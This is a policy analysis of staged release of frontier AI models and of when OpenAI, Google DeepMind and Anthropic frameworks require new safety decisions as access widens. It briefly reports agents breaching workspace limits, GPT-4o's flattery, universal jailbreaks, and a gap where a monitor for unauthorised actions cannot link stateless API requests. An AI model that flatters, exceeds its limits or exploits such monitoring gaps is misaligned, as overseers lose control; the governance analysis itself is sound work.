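The kind of access is worth judging as well as the model. Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* that safety depends on the context in which people use a model and on the system built around it.

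Refusing access also has drawbacks. Kembery and Reed write that it can delay safety research, keep people from valuable uses and concentrate power over AI in fewer hands. Anyone setting a policy that requires strong evidence before each expansion should therefore also consider who loses out while the developer gathers it.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would take much of the decision away from developers. They sort AI systems into tiers for learning, for research and development, and for the most capable work. They assess each system on four measures: its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of the field it works in, and its intended use and safety record. The system goes into the highest tier indicated by any one of these. They would prefer an independent body to set the tiers.

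Toh and Jain's framework includes a rule for widening access, although they say the framework is not a plan for gradual release. A system that has passed the dangerous-capability tests for its tier and met the other safety requirements gets the broadest access the tier allows. Until the developer supplies that evidence, the system gets the narrowest access or is temporarily placed in the next tier up. The rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, but someone still has to decide what counts as passing.

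### A head start for defenders

OpenAI also released GPT-2 in stages to give other people time to adapt. Solaiman and colleagues hoped that researchers would find ways to limit misuse and that the public would become a little more suspicious of what it read. It is hard to check whether the public did. Adaptation is easier to measure in cybersecurity, because defenders can use a model to find and fix software flaws before attackers get it.

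*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) calls this differential access, in which developers shape who can use a model's cyber abilities so that defenders have the advantage. Low-risk abilities could go to everyone, with extra help for defenders who lack the money or skill to use them. Medium-risk abilities would go to a managed list of users, and the most dangerous to a select few. To choose between these approaches, a developer assesses the model, sets a goal, and considers how important each group of defenders is and how securely that group could use the model. This process determines who should have access now, but none of its six steps is a test for moving the same model from the select few to the managed list, or from the list to everyone.

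Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, try to calculate how long the head start should last. They treat each software flaw as a race between an attacker and a defender. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. Each week, each side completes its next task with some probability κ, so the task takes 1/κ weeks on average.

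To get the probabilities, Landolt and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play five security experts, who made estimates from published test results. For someone using Claude Mythos Preview, the first version of Anthropic's Mythos, the weekly chance of success was 0.31 for finding a flaw, 0.26 for writing an exploit, 0.31 for writing a patch and 0.37 for testing it. Shipping takes one week. The attacker therefore needs an average of

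1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 weeks,

and the defender needs

1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10.2 weeks.

The table repeats the sum for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, and for the case where only the defender has the newer model.

| Who has which model | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender ships a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
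| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

If both sides get the new model together, both work faster, but the attacker's lead grows from about one and a half weeks to three. If the defender gets it first, the patch comes out before the exploit. (These sums cover a single flaw and leave out a shortcut that is in the full calculation: an attacker can study a patch to work out the flaw it repairs.)

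The best head start for Mythos Preview was 12 weeks with one flaw to fix and 24 weeks with two to fix at once. The 24-week head start reduced the frequency of attacks by about a fifth. Both results depend on how much a week's delay costs the developer, which Landolt and colleagues had to assume because there is no public data. They also assumed that attackers stay a full model generation behind. That would no longer be true if the weights leaked or, as Gipiškis and colleagues warn, a rival released an equally capable model without restrictions.

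In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) measured the effects of Project Glasswing, a programme that gave a group of large American technology firms access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026. He compared them with Chinese and Russian firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed relative to the excluded firms, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Attackers had been exploiting 1.4% of their disclosed flaws within a month, and that share fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms.

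That share fell because the number of disclosed flaws rose while the number exploited stayed the same. If a firm discloses more than twice as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number, the share falls by more than half. Mosk's results are good evidence that the extra disclosures didn't help attackers, but weaker evidence that early access prevented attacks. He does note that the pattern is consistent with defenders finding flaws before attackers did.

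The head start also affected independent researchers outside the programme, who earn money by reporting flaws and didn't have the model. Those who had worked only on the partners' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. That may have helped those companies, but they were excluded from the programme and still had to defend their products with weaker tools.

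This work suggests that before a developer gives everyone a model that can find software flaws, it could ask whether defenders have finished their repairs, in addition to the usual question of whether its own safeguards are ready. Landolt and colleagues have the developer set the date for wider access in advance, and nothing that happens during the head start can change it. A developer could instead check whether its partners are still finding serious flaws faster than they can fix them, and whether customers have installed the patches. Checking installation would require new data, since Mosk could see when firms released fixes but not when users installed them.

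### The case against staging

In the blog post *Staged release*, Stein-Perlman (2024) doubts that staging adds much. He says the term has become vague since GPT-2 and can mean releasing a weaker version first, starting with few users, or holding back features such as fine-tuning and plugins. He argues that there is little need to smooth the jump from one model to the next, because new models rarely advance the frontier by much. If a developer also tests well for dangerous abilities, leaves a margin for error, guards against jailbreaks and monitors use, staging seems unnecessary to him.

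He qualifies both arguments. Staging would matter more once small advances could make catastrophic misuse possible, and in 2024 he thought no company was doing everything else very well. He therefore tentatively asks developers to release a frontier model first without fine-tuning or powerful scaffolding (software that helps a model carry out complex tasks), and to use that period to find and fix problems. Alternatively, they could give fuller access to trusted users, or to a group small enough to watch closely.

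One reader replied that users normally build the scaffolding, so a developer would have trouble withholding it. Stein-Perlman answered that a company could withhold its own private scaffolding, which may work better than anyone else's. Another reader pointed out that rate limits, monitoring and terms of service can prevent some kinds of scaffolding during an early stage. On the main argument, he agreed that staging is unnecessary if a model does little more than its predecessors, but only if it also has no weaknesses that somewhat broader testing would reveal. He added that staging at least keeps a developer from publishing the weights immediately, which he considered one of the most important reasons to demand it.

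The releases of 2026 are strong evidence against the claim that jumps are small. Mosk reports that Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on a US government test of writing exploits, while the best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored 40.7 and 38.1. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Mythos Preview solved 73% of a set of expert hacking exercises that no model could solve a year earlier. It also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, although the network had no active defenders. OpenAI's cyber rating for GPT-6 Astra also suggests a large jump. Stein-Perlman's reasoning therefore implies that staging has become more important.

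Some jumps in capability are still small. In the estimates that Landolt and colleagues used, the weekly chance of writing an exploit rose from 0.12 to 0.14 between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and then to 0.26 with Mythos Preview. When they varied the estimates to allow for uncertainty, giving defenders a head start was the best choice in 80% of cases even for the small jump. It reduced attacks by an average of 14%, compared with 23% for Mythos Preview with a single flaw, and in some cases it had no benefit. Stein-Perlman's argument therefore supports shorter stages for modest releases better than it supports no stages.

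The size of the jump also depends on who is getting access. By the time a developer opens a model to the public, its partners may have used it for months, but the public goes straight from the best model previously on sale to the new one. Rivals may also have released similar models by then, making the public's jump smaller, so a decision made before the partners' stage may be out of date.

Finally, Stein-Perlman was writing about misuse, but staging can also limit other problems, such as the flattery that followed OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o.

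### How many of these works give a test?

Thirteen of these works recommend a way to release models or widen access to them. Only two set a condition for every step, and one of those is written for releases like GPT-2's, where each step makes a larger model available.

| What has to happen before the next step | Works |
|---|---|
| The developer meets a condition at every step | Kembery and Reed; *How to design an AI ethics board* |
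| The developer meets a condition for publishing weights or for the broadest access | Seger and colleagues; Gipiškis and colleagues; Toh and Jain |
| A fixed period passes | Landolt and colleagues |
| No specific condition: go gradually, control access or learn from early users | Solaiman and colleagues; *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*; Shevlane; Solaiman; Partnership on AI; Stein-Perlman; *Asymmetry by Design* |

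The conditions "no meaningful misuse", "minimal systemic risk" and "a clear safety case" all leave the developer or its board to decide how much evidence is enough. To create a go or no-go test that outsiders could check, a developer would have to name the harm it is worried about, state the evidence it needs before giving access to the next group of users, and give someone the power to refuse. Kembery and Reed ask developers to put most of this in writing, but a developer could follow their advice and still require very little evidence.

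## OpenAI's rule: reassess when deployment conditions change

Section 3.2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) sets out when an earlier safety judgment stops covering a release. OpenAI applies the framework to any "new or updated deployment" that might plausibly cross a capability threshold, if no existing Safeguards Report addresses that threshold's risks.

OpenAI gives four examples of cases its framework covers. Three are every frontier model it plans to release externally, any agentic system (even one only staff will use) that substantially advances what AI can do, and small updates or distilled models whose abilities increase unexpectedly. The other is the most relevant to a staged rollout because it concerns a model already in use. OpenAI applies the framework again after a significant change in deployment conditions, such as "enabling finetuning, releasing weights,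 or significant new features", if the change makes the old Capabilities Report or Safeguards Report "no longer reasonably applicable".

Under this rule, a new step in a rollout needs a new decision only if someone compares the new conditions with the old reports and concludes that the reports no longer fit. OpenAI doesn't define "significant" or "reasonably". It also doesn't define "deployment", so it is unclear whether opening a paid product to free users counts as a new deployment, an updated one or the same one.

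The rule also covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model far below the High threshold in every field could go from ten users to a billion without triggering it. Opening a fitness chatbot to children wouldn't trigger it either, even if the chatbot gave them harmful diet advice. OpenAI tests how its models respond to users under 18, but not as part of this framework.

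### Who applies the rule

If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed. The leadership can act without the group, so the group cannot block action by delaying. The board can reverse a decision.

OpenAI doesn't say who should notice that a case is doubtful. A product manager who sees no problem with an expansion might never ask the group about it. Any employee can report a suspected violation, but only if they know about the change. OpenAI promises to document the group's reasoning in cases that reach it, so an expansion that nobody refers to the group may leave no record.

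When the group does review a deployment, it considers the model's abilities, how the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards, and the risk that other developers' models already create. That last factor can change between release steps even if OpenAI changes nothing. The group's finding applies to the proposed deployment, so it could support access for partners but not for the public.

OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards, which is reasonable because a model keeps its trained refusals in every product, and a filter that recognises a request for a weapon recipe can usually do so in an app or through an API. But OpenAI can still reassess a safeguard that it reuses. In September 2026 it released two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, with the safeguards it had built for their GPT-5.6 predecessors. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which has an appendix on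 the two models, the advisory group still made a recommendation and the leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient for the launch.

Some safeguards, such as the monitor that checks Astra for unauthorised actions, don't transfer fully. Some requests through OpenAI's Responses API carry no lasting conversation identifier. The monitor can check each of these requests and raise an alert, but it can't link them into one sequence or automatically pause the conversation. A Safeguards Report that relied on pausing a long task would not apply to customers who use the model this way.

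### Five expansions of access

Adding fine-tuning is the easiest case because OpenAI names it, but it may affect the two reports differently. OpenAI measures dangerous abilities on a version of the model that refuses almost nothing, so a customer who trains away the refusals may only uncover abilities that the tests already found. The customer might also add new abilities, though, and OpenAI says its tests should reflect the access it expects to give. Fine-tuning is a bigger problem for the Safeguards Report, because if that report relies on refusals, a customer who trains them away removes the safeguard.

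Moving a model from the API to a consumer app, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1 in 2025, may call for a new safety assessment, depending on what the app adds. A browser or access to the user's email could count as a significant new feature. A plain chat window probably wouldn't, since API customers can already connect the model to their own tools. The app is likely to have more users, with less expertise, but moving from an app to the API may be more worrying for severe harm, because the API lets people send requests automatically and in bulk.

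A company can open a paid product to free users without changing any feature, but the conclusions in its Safeguards Report may depend on users paying, even if this isn't stated. A payment card helps identify a user and makes it more expensive to return after a ban. OpenAI lists measures against banned users who return at scale as a possible safeguard, and it suggests testing how many accounts attackers can open without detection. If testers tried this only with paid accounts, the result may not hold for free ones.

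Expanding to a new country is similar. The old reports may still apply if the model, product and evidence are all equally relevant there, but they may not if OpenAI tested its filters mainly in English and most of the new users write in another language, or if it can't check identities as reliably. OpenAI restricts access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities in what it calls high-risk jurisdictions. Location is already part of the safety case, so OpenAI would need to make a new judgment to lift one of those restrictions, even if the law allowed it.

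The rule is hardest to apply when the number of users rises tenfold and nothing else changes. The framework's examples of changed deployment conditions all involve features, fine-tuning or weights, not the number of users. They are only examples, so growth could still make a report inapplicable. Suppose a service has 10 million conversations a day, its filters send one in 100,000 to human reviewers, and the reviewers can handle 500 cases a day. They receive 100. If traffic grows tenfold, they receive 1,000. After ten days, 5,000 cases are waiting and a new one will wait ten days for review, so a Safeguards Report that assumed same-day review is now wrong.

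OpenAI has a partial remedy for this. It sets a minimum level of effectiveness for each safeguard and commits to reviewing safeguards that seem to be failing, which would cover a growing queue. But that review would come after the safeguard had begun to fail, whereas a review before the expansion could have led OpenAI to hire more reviewers in time. Growth also tends to be gradual, so there may be no single event that prompts anyone to check whether the report still applies.

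The framework mentions scale in one place. For a model at the High level in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI doesn't give a number for "large-scale", but it evidently accepts that giving the same model to more of its staff can require stronger safeguards.

### When the safety case depends on who the users are

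How much an expansion matters depends heavily on why the developer thought the earlier release was safe. One claim OpenAI accepts is "trust-based access", meaning that approved users won't use the model in a way that risks severe harm. To support this claim, OpenAI might point to long relationships with customers, identity checks, or rules that give advanced abilities only to trusted organisations.

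The argument's premises are that only a certain group can use the dangerous ability and that nobody in that group will use it to cause severe harm. Once the developer admits people who have not passed the same checks, the second premise no longer covers everyone with access. The new users may all be harmless, but the old report contains no evidence that they are. The developer has to make the case again, either by vetting the new users or by showing that its other safeguards are good enough without vetting.

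Admitting more people through the same checks is a smaller change, but it still adds risk. Suppose the checks let through one dangerous person for every 10,000 people they accept. A group of 200 has about a 2% chance of including such a person, and a group of 20,000 has about an 86% chance. Attackers also have more accounts to steal. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes stolen accounts and approved users who go beyond their approved work. Individual users must turn on stronger account security to use Daybreak Blue.

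OpenAI lists "iterated deployment to wider user groups" as a safeguard that can support a trust claim and, when combined with careful monitoring for abuse, as a way to test that claim. This makes sense for widening access among vetted users, because a small first group limits the damage if the vetting is poor and may show how to improve it. It makes less sense for a move from vetted users to everyone. A month without detected abuse by 200 security firms is some evidence that those firms are trustworthy, but little evidence that the general public is. A developer that counted the expansion itself as a safeguard could end up using its decision to admit unvetted users as evidence that its users can be trusted.

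A case that rests on refusals and filters built for everyone, by contrast, starts from the assumption that some users are hostile. When OpenAI tested Astra's protections, its internal attackers could read the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies, which outsiders can't see. Four private firms also attacked the model and were told which layer of protection had blocked them. They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for gaining forbidden help while keeping the model's abilities intact. But OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with writing exploits, and it added protections against them.

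Admitting unvetted users doesn't contradict a safety case based on tested protections. The number of users still matters, because more people will look for a way around those protections. OpenAI considers it likely that any model of this type has some universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without changes, and one person who finds one can share it. The case therefore weakens as the number of users grows, whereas a case based purely on trust fails as soon as the first unvetted user gets in. Before opening a product with broadly tested protections to more of the public, a developer might only need to confirm that the tests are still current and the monitors can handle the traffic, but it would have to make the determination again before opening a trusted-access product to the public.

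### What OpenAI recorded for GPT-6 Astra

Astra's release in September 2026 relied on both kinds of argument. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in the model. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold. In one test, Astra built a working attack on a web browser in 29 hours without expert guidance. The browser turned out to lack some of its usual protections, so OpenAI asked the model to adapt the attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. In tests by Irregular, an outside security laboratory, Astra broke into browsers, phones and cloud databases, but not into any fully hardened target.

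The April 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical cyber model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. It paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, when new safety and security requirements were in place. But it designated Astra as Critical under the existing framework, whose example safeguards are for High models. Outsiders could read about the protections OpenAI had chosen for Astra, but they had no published Critical standard to compare them with.

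OpenAI judged on 1 September that the safeguards were sufficient for release. It launched the model gradually two days later (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, a limited set of organisations got access that day. Subscribers to ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans would follow "over the coming days", along with customers of the API and of Amazon's cloud service, AWS, but the list did not include free users.

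The system card records a single determination, made by the leadership on the advisory group's recommendation, that the safeguards were sufficient for "Astra's public launch". OpenAI had already planned the wider release, so it is reasonable to read this as one decision covering both the first organisations and the paying customers who got access a few days later. A second full determination would probably have added little, because the refusals and filters were meant for the general public from the start and a few days would have produced little new evidence about rare failures. However, OpenAI did not publish any condition that the first group's experience had to meet before the others got access.

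The advanced cybersecurity abilities are a harder test of the rule. OpenAI planned to extend them from alpha testers to Daybreak Blue users, and the system card shows how much Daybreak Blue loosens the model's restrictions.

| Type of cybersecurity task | Astra with standard access | Astra with Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 2.4% completed | 92% completed |
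| Simulated attacks to test a system's defences | 7.4% completed | 76.9% completed |

For these tasks, Daybreak Blue removes most of the protection that refusals give, and OpenAI relies much more on the user's identity and purpose. Some restrictions remain. On a separate test of arbitrary cyber requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5% even with Daybreak Blue. OpenAI also still monitors trusted users.

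OpenAI's tests of this configuration before the main launch are useful evidence of what the next group would be able to do. But OpenAI ran them mainly to check that the safeguards let defenders work, and they can't show whether a larger group of defenders will be as trustworthy as the alpha testers. Based on the argument about trust, the move from testers to Daybreak Blue is the step in Astra's rollout that most needs its own decision, or at least a recorded check that the vetting is good enough for the larger group.

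The system card doesn't record a reassessment. It describes the plan to broaden access in phases, with stronger verification and monitoring, but gives no dates and no test for moving to the next phase. None of its change log entries, dated 9, 22 and 29 September, concerns wider access to Astra's cyber abilities. The public record doesn't show whether OpenAI made a later decision and kept it internal or treated the launch determination as covering Daybreak Blue. It may have done the latter, since the summary of the Safeguards Report behind that determination describes the scheme.

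OpenAI did record a new safety decision when it put the unchanged model into a new product. On 29 September it launched dots, continuously running agents powered by Astra. Each has its own cloud computer and browser, and can follow up on work by email, text message and Slack. OpenAI wrote a Safeguards Report for dots, and the advisory group and leadership again reviewed the safeguards and found them sufficient for the public launch.

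OpenAI reused its earlier findings about Astra's biological and cyber abilities, and checked that the filters behaved similarly in dots and in its coding tool, Codex. The filters blocked 92% of requests for exploit development and simulated attacks in both. They blocked 87.5% of high-risk cyber activity in dots and 85% in Codex. Most of the new tests were about what an agent might do while working for a long time without supervision.

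One of those tests gave a dot a series of related tasks in the same workspace, with limits that changed from task to task. OpenAI found moderate breaches of those limits in 8.6% of samples with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten. It found no severe breaches. Human testers also found that dots needed to be more careful about disclosing sensitive information and asking for permission, and OpenAI changed the instructions before launch. A review that checked only whether the model's weights had changed would not have found these problems.

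Astra and the models released after it therefore have the following record in the system card.

| Step | What changed | Determination in the system card |
|---|---|---|
| Astra to a limited set of organisations, 3 September | New model | Yes, for the "public launch" |
| Astra to paid ChatGPT plans, the API and AWS, planned for the following days | More users and more interfaces | No separate one |
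| Advanced cyber abilities from alpha testers to Daybreak Blue, planned for after launch | More users, who depend on vetting | No separate one |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, 22 September | New models, with reused safeguards | Yes |
| Dots, 29 September | New product, same model | Yes |

This fits the examples in section 3.2, where OpenAI lists new models and significant new features but not new groups of users. It also fits what OpenAI promised to publish. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's April 2025 announcement of the framework's current version, promises to publish the company's findings with each frontier model release. Its past examples include Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, so OpenAI was already publishing reports for some new products. The announcement makes no such promise about giving more people access to an existing product.

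### The promised rewrite

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the framework would change and says the aim is to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the existing framework dates from 2023. The announcement was mainly about the dangers of developing and testing models inside the company, and OpenAI did not say whether it would change the scope rule in section 3.2.

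No new version appears to have come out by early December. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, has one heading for external deployment, about protection against misuse and misalignment "at scale", and no separate heading for moving from one group of outside users to another.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It did not replace the *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI called "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so the April 2025 scope rule still seems to be in force.

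Two additions could close most of the gaps in that rule. OpenAI could list a change in who has access among its examples of changed deployment conditions, at least where the Safeguards Report relies on trust. It could also require written reasons whenever it decides that an old report still covers a wider release. Small expansions would then need only a short note, and the advisory group could review the notes to see whether many small expansions had added up to a large one.

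## Frameworks that tie the decision to one point in the rollout

OpenAI asks whether conditions have changed since its last safety reports. Other developers name an event, such as a first release outside the company, and must make a decision or publish an analysis when it happens. They use their own judgment about the steps before and after it. This kind of rule is easier to check, because outsiders can usually tell whether a release has happened, but its effect depends heavily on which event the developer picks. Google DeepMind has moved its event earlier in the rollout. Anthropic's event depends on how a model compares with those the company has already analysed.

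### Google DeepMind's approval point

Google DeepMind calls its main capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches the cybersecurity level, for example, if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale.

Under version 2.0 of the framework, from February 2025, staff wrote a safety case for a model that had reached a critical level, and a corporate body reviewed the case. The process ended with "general availability deployment occurring only if it is approved" (Google DeepMind, 2025). A limited preview could therefore go ahead before anyone had approved the safety case. This wording was in force when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to subscribers, and then to free users, in the spring of 2025.

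Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) moved the approval point that September. Under this version, "external deployments of a model take place only after the appropriate governance function" finds the safety case adequate for each critical level the model has reached. A developer with this rule that planned to give such a model to ten partners in March and to the public in July would need an approved case by March.

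Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April 2026 and appears to be still in force. It keeps the words "external deployments", but the reviewers who give approval now judge the residual risk, meaning the risk left after safeguards. If the model has reached a critical level, a safety case supports that judgment. Google DeepMind also added lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe. A model at one of these levels needs a residual risk assessment but no safety case.

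| Version | Release that needs approval | What the reviewers approve |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, February 2025 | General availability | The safety case |
| 3.0, September 2025 | Any external deployment | The safety case for each critical level reached |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Any external deployment | The residual risk, with a safety case at a critical level |

The current version includes an exception for limited previews. Google DeepMind normally tests a new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before its first external deployment, but it may skip those tests for what it calls a low-risk external deployment, a small, private release to particular groups or organisations. In that case, the reviewers must find that the residual risk is acceptable even if the model has reached a critical level.

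This exception lets Google assume that a model has dangerous capabilities and ask whether a trial would be safe anyway. Google could give an untested model to five outside biologists if its reviewers were satisfied that those five could be trusted with a model able to help make a weapon. It would need to run the capability tests before releasing the same model to everyone a month later, because a public release doesn't qualify for the exception. Holding a trial before the tests makes sense when the tests take weeks and the first users are few and well known. But the definition of "low-risk" covers only the size and privacy of the release. A small private release of a very dangerous model fits that definition, so the reviewers have to judge whether the model is too dangerous to release even to a small group.

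### Which later steps need another approval

Google DeepMind doesn't say directly whether widening access to an unchanged model counts as a new external deployment, but the best reading is that moving from a private trial to a public release does. The glossary lists the two as different types of external deployment, and version 3.1 has reviewers consider the increase in likely harm from "the proposed external deployment". Reviewers may also consider a deployment's scope, since a small private release can pose much less risk than a large public one. A finding that relied on the audience being small would therefore not support a release to a large audience.

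The framework gives much less guidance once the model is on general release. Extending access from paying customers to free users, or from Canada to Brazil, adds people to a public release that the reviewers have already approved. Google DeepMind's explicit rules call for repeating the capability assessment when a new version of a model has materially greater capabilities and the increase could undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk. They don't cover a larger audience, which could also undermine those reasons.

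Monitoring after release partly makes up for this. Google DeepMind may update its assessments in response to incidents, and material changes to a safety case go back to the reviewers. But these steps, like the review of failing safeguards that OpenAI commits to, would usually happen after the new users had gained access.

If a model reaches none of the thresholds, the initial assessment is enough for Google DeepMind to treat the risk as acceptable for deployment to any audience. This is reasonable for the severe harms the framework covers, if the tests were good. Like OpenAI's framework, it does not cover less serious harms.

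Google DeepMind has already changed which internal deployments need approval for models able to speed up AI research. Version 3.0 of its framework required approval before "large scale" internal deployment. Version 3.1 requires it before "high-risk" internal deployment, defined by what employees will use the model for, such as building security systems or automating AI research. A similar change for outside users would improve the exception for limited previews, because ten people using a model to break into software are more worrying than a hundred using it to write poetry.

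The public can't see much of the approval process. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the new governance section "thin" and criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgment. The section is a single paragraph and doesn't identify the "appropriate governance function", so outsiders can't tell who approved a release.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reported that only a select group of trusted cyber defenders would get the model at first, through the Fairwind Program. Google said the model had found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide. Zorz (2026), in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, added that the defenders would use Argon without its cyber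 guardrails, and that developers, businesses and consumers would get the model later.

The condition for the next step was loose. Schenck (2026), in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, wrote that access would start expanding to subscribers of Google AI Ultra, a paid plan, once Google was convinced the model was robust enough.

Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the wider release 13 days later, on 13 October, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, opening access to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. According to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026), developers and businesses got the model through Google's API. Ultra subscribers got it in Antigravity, a coding tool, and Ultra and Pro subscribers got it in the Gemini app and in Google Search's AI Mode. Google also extended the Fairwind Program to hundreds of additional partners.

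Under version 2.0 of the framework, the September step would not have needed an approved safety case, because Argon was not yet generally available. Under version 3.1, Google could meet the rule in two ways before the defenders got access. It could test Argon for dangerous capabilities and, if the model had reached a threshold, have the reviewers approve the residual risk. Or it could treat the release as low-risk and have the reviewers accept the risk without those tests.

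Outsiders could not read Google's full report when the first group started using the model. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is dated October, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which describes Google's approach to safety and security, came out on the day of the wider release. These publication dates don't show when Google ran its tests, and it may have finished most of them before 30 September.

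The report assesses Argon against the thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, and includes tests by independent evaluators. Google also measured how well the safeguards cover dangerous requests and resist jailbreaks. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although some parts were becoming automated. A separate section covers trusted access through the Fairwind Program, so one document addresses both vetted defenders and the general public.

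As with OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, the safety of the September release depended heavily on who the users were, whereas the safety of the public release depends much more on filters and refusals. Thirteen days of use by the defenders could show Google Argon's capabilities and its usefulness for defence, but very little about how well the guardrails would work, because the defenders weren't using them. If "robust enough" meant resistant to misuse, Google had to get most of its evidence from deliberate attacks on the version with guardrails.

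Adding hundreds of Fairwind partners may matter more than its place in the announcement suggests. If 300 new partners each gave ten employees access without the guardrails, the vetting would have to work for 3,000 more people. Google DeepMind doesn't specify how large a private release can get before it no longer counts as small. A careful company would check its vetting again before such an expansion, even if it could still describe the scheme as small and private.

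Google's *Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app* (2026) lists Pro and Ultra subscribers, but not free users, as having access to the model in the app. If Google opens Argon to free users without changing the model, the framework does not make clear whether the reviewers have to approve that step.

### Anthropic's rule

Anthropic's July 2026 policy, version 3.4, mainly specifies what the company has to publish and when. Risk Reports are due every three to six months, whatever stage a rollout has reached, and each covers Anthropic's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication.

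Between reports, Anthropic must publish an extra analysis in two situations. The first is when it publicly deploys a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in a Risk Report, system card or other public document. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, automated research and development, and high-stakes misalignment, in which an AI system with access to sensitive assets might sabotage the people relying on it. The second situation is when models used inside the company pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those already analysed, in which case Anthropic has 30 days to publish.

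Widening access to a model that Anthropic has already analysed doesn't meet the condition for public deployment. Suppose capability could be measured on a single scale, and let c(m) be the capability of model m. If A is the set of models already analysed, an extra analysis is due when Anthropic publicly deploys m and

c(m) is significantly greater than the highest c(a) for any model a in A.

Once Anthropic has published an analysis of a model, that model joins the set against which its capability is compared. It can't be significantly more capable than the most capable model in a set that includes it, so it can't meet the condition, regardless of how many people use it or who they are.

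For example, Anthropic might give a new model to ten partners in March and publish a system card that analyses all the relevant risks. If it opened the model to everyone in July, it would not have to do another analysis, even if the March analysis had relied on the partners being trustworthy. If it had published nothing in March, it would have to publish an analysis for the July release, as long as the model was still significantly more capable than the ones already covered. It is harder to say whether the March release was itself a public deployment, and Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos led to a dispute about this.

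The two situations can also leave out risks from a preview that doesn't count as public. Anthropic will nearly always use the model internally as well, but the rule for internal models covers only misalignment and automated research. If the model's main danger was that an outside partner might use it to make a biological weapon, Anthropic could therefore give that partner access without having to do an extra analysis. Neither situation's list of risks includes cyberattacks, although they were the main reason for staging several of the largest releases of 2026. Anthropic can analyse them voluntarily, and a Risk Report may cover threats beyond the required ones.

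The regular reports would eventually cover some expansions. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic commits to either keeping the safeguard as described or reporting noteworthy changes, generally in a later report. It also says it should make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. This provision would apply if Anthropic dropped customer vetting that a report had described, but probably not if the number of users grew tenfold while every safeguard stayed as described.

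The wait could be about seven months. If a report published on 1 January covers Anthropic's models as of 2 December, and the company widens access a day later, the next report might not appear until 1 July. A rollout as fast as Argon's could begin and end between two reports.

People at Anthropic could stop an individual step in a rollout. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" deployment decisions, reviews major contracts such as deployment partnerships, and settles questions about what the policy means. The officer might well review an expansion to a large new partner. But the policy doesn't define which expansions are relevant, and it doesn't require a public record of these approvals. In each Risk Report, Anthropic must reassess whether certain decisions to use a model internally still seem reasonable, but it doesn't have to do this for decisions to give more outsiders access.

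### Why Anthropic reports on a schedule

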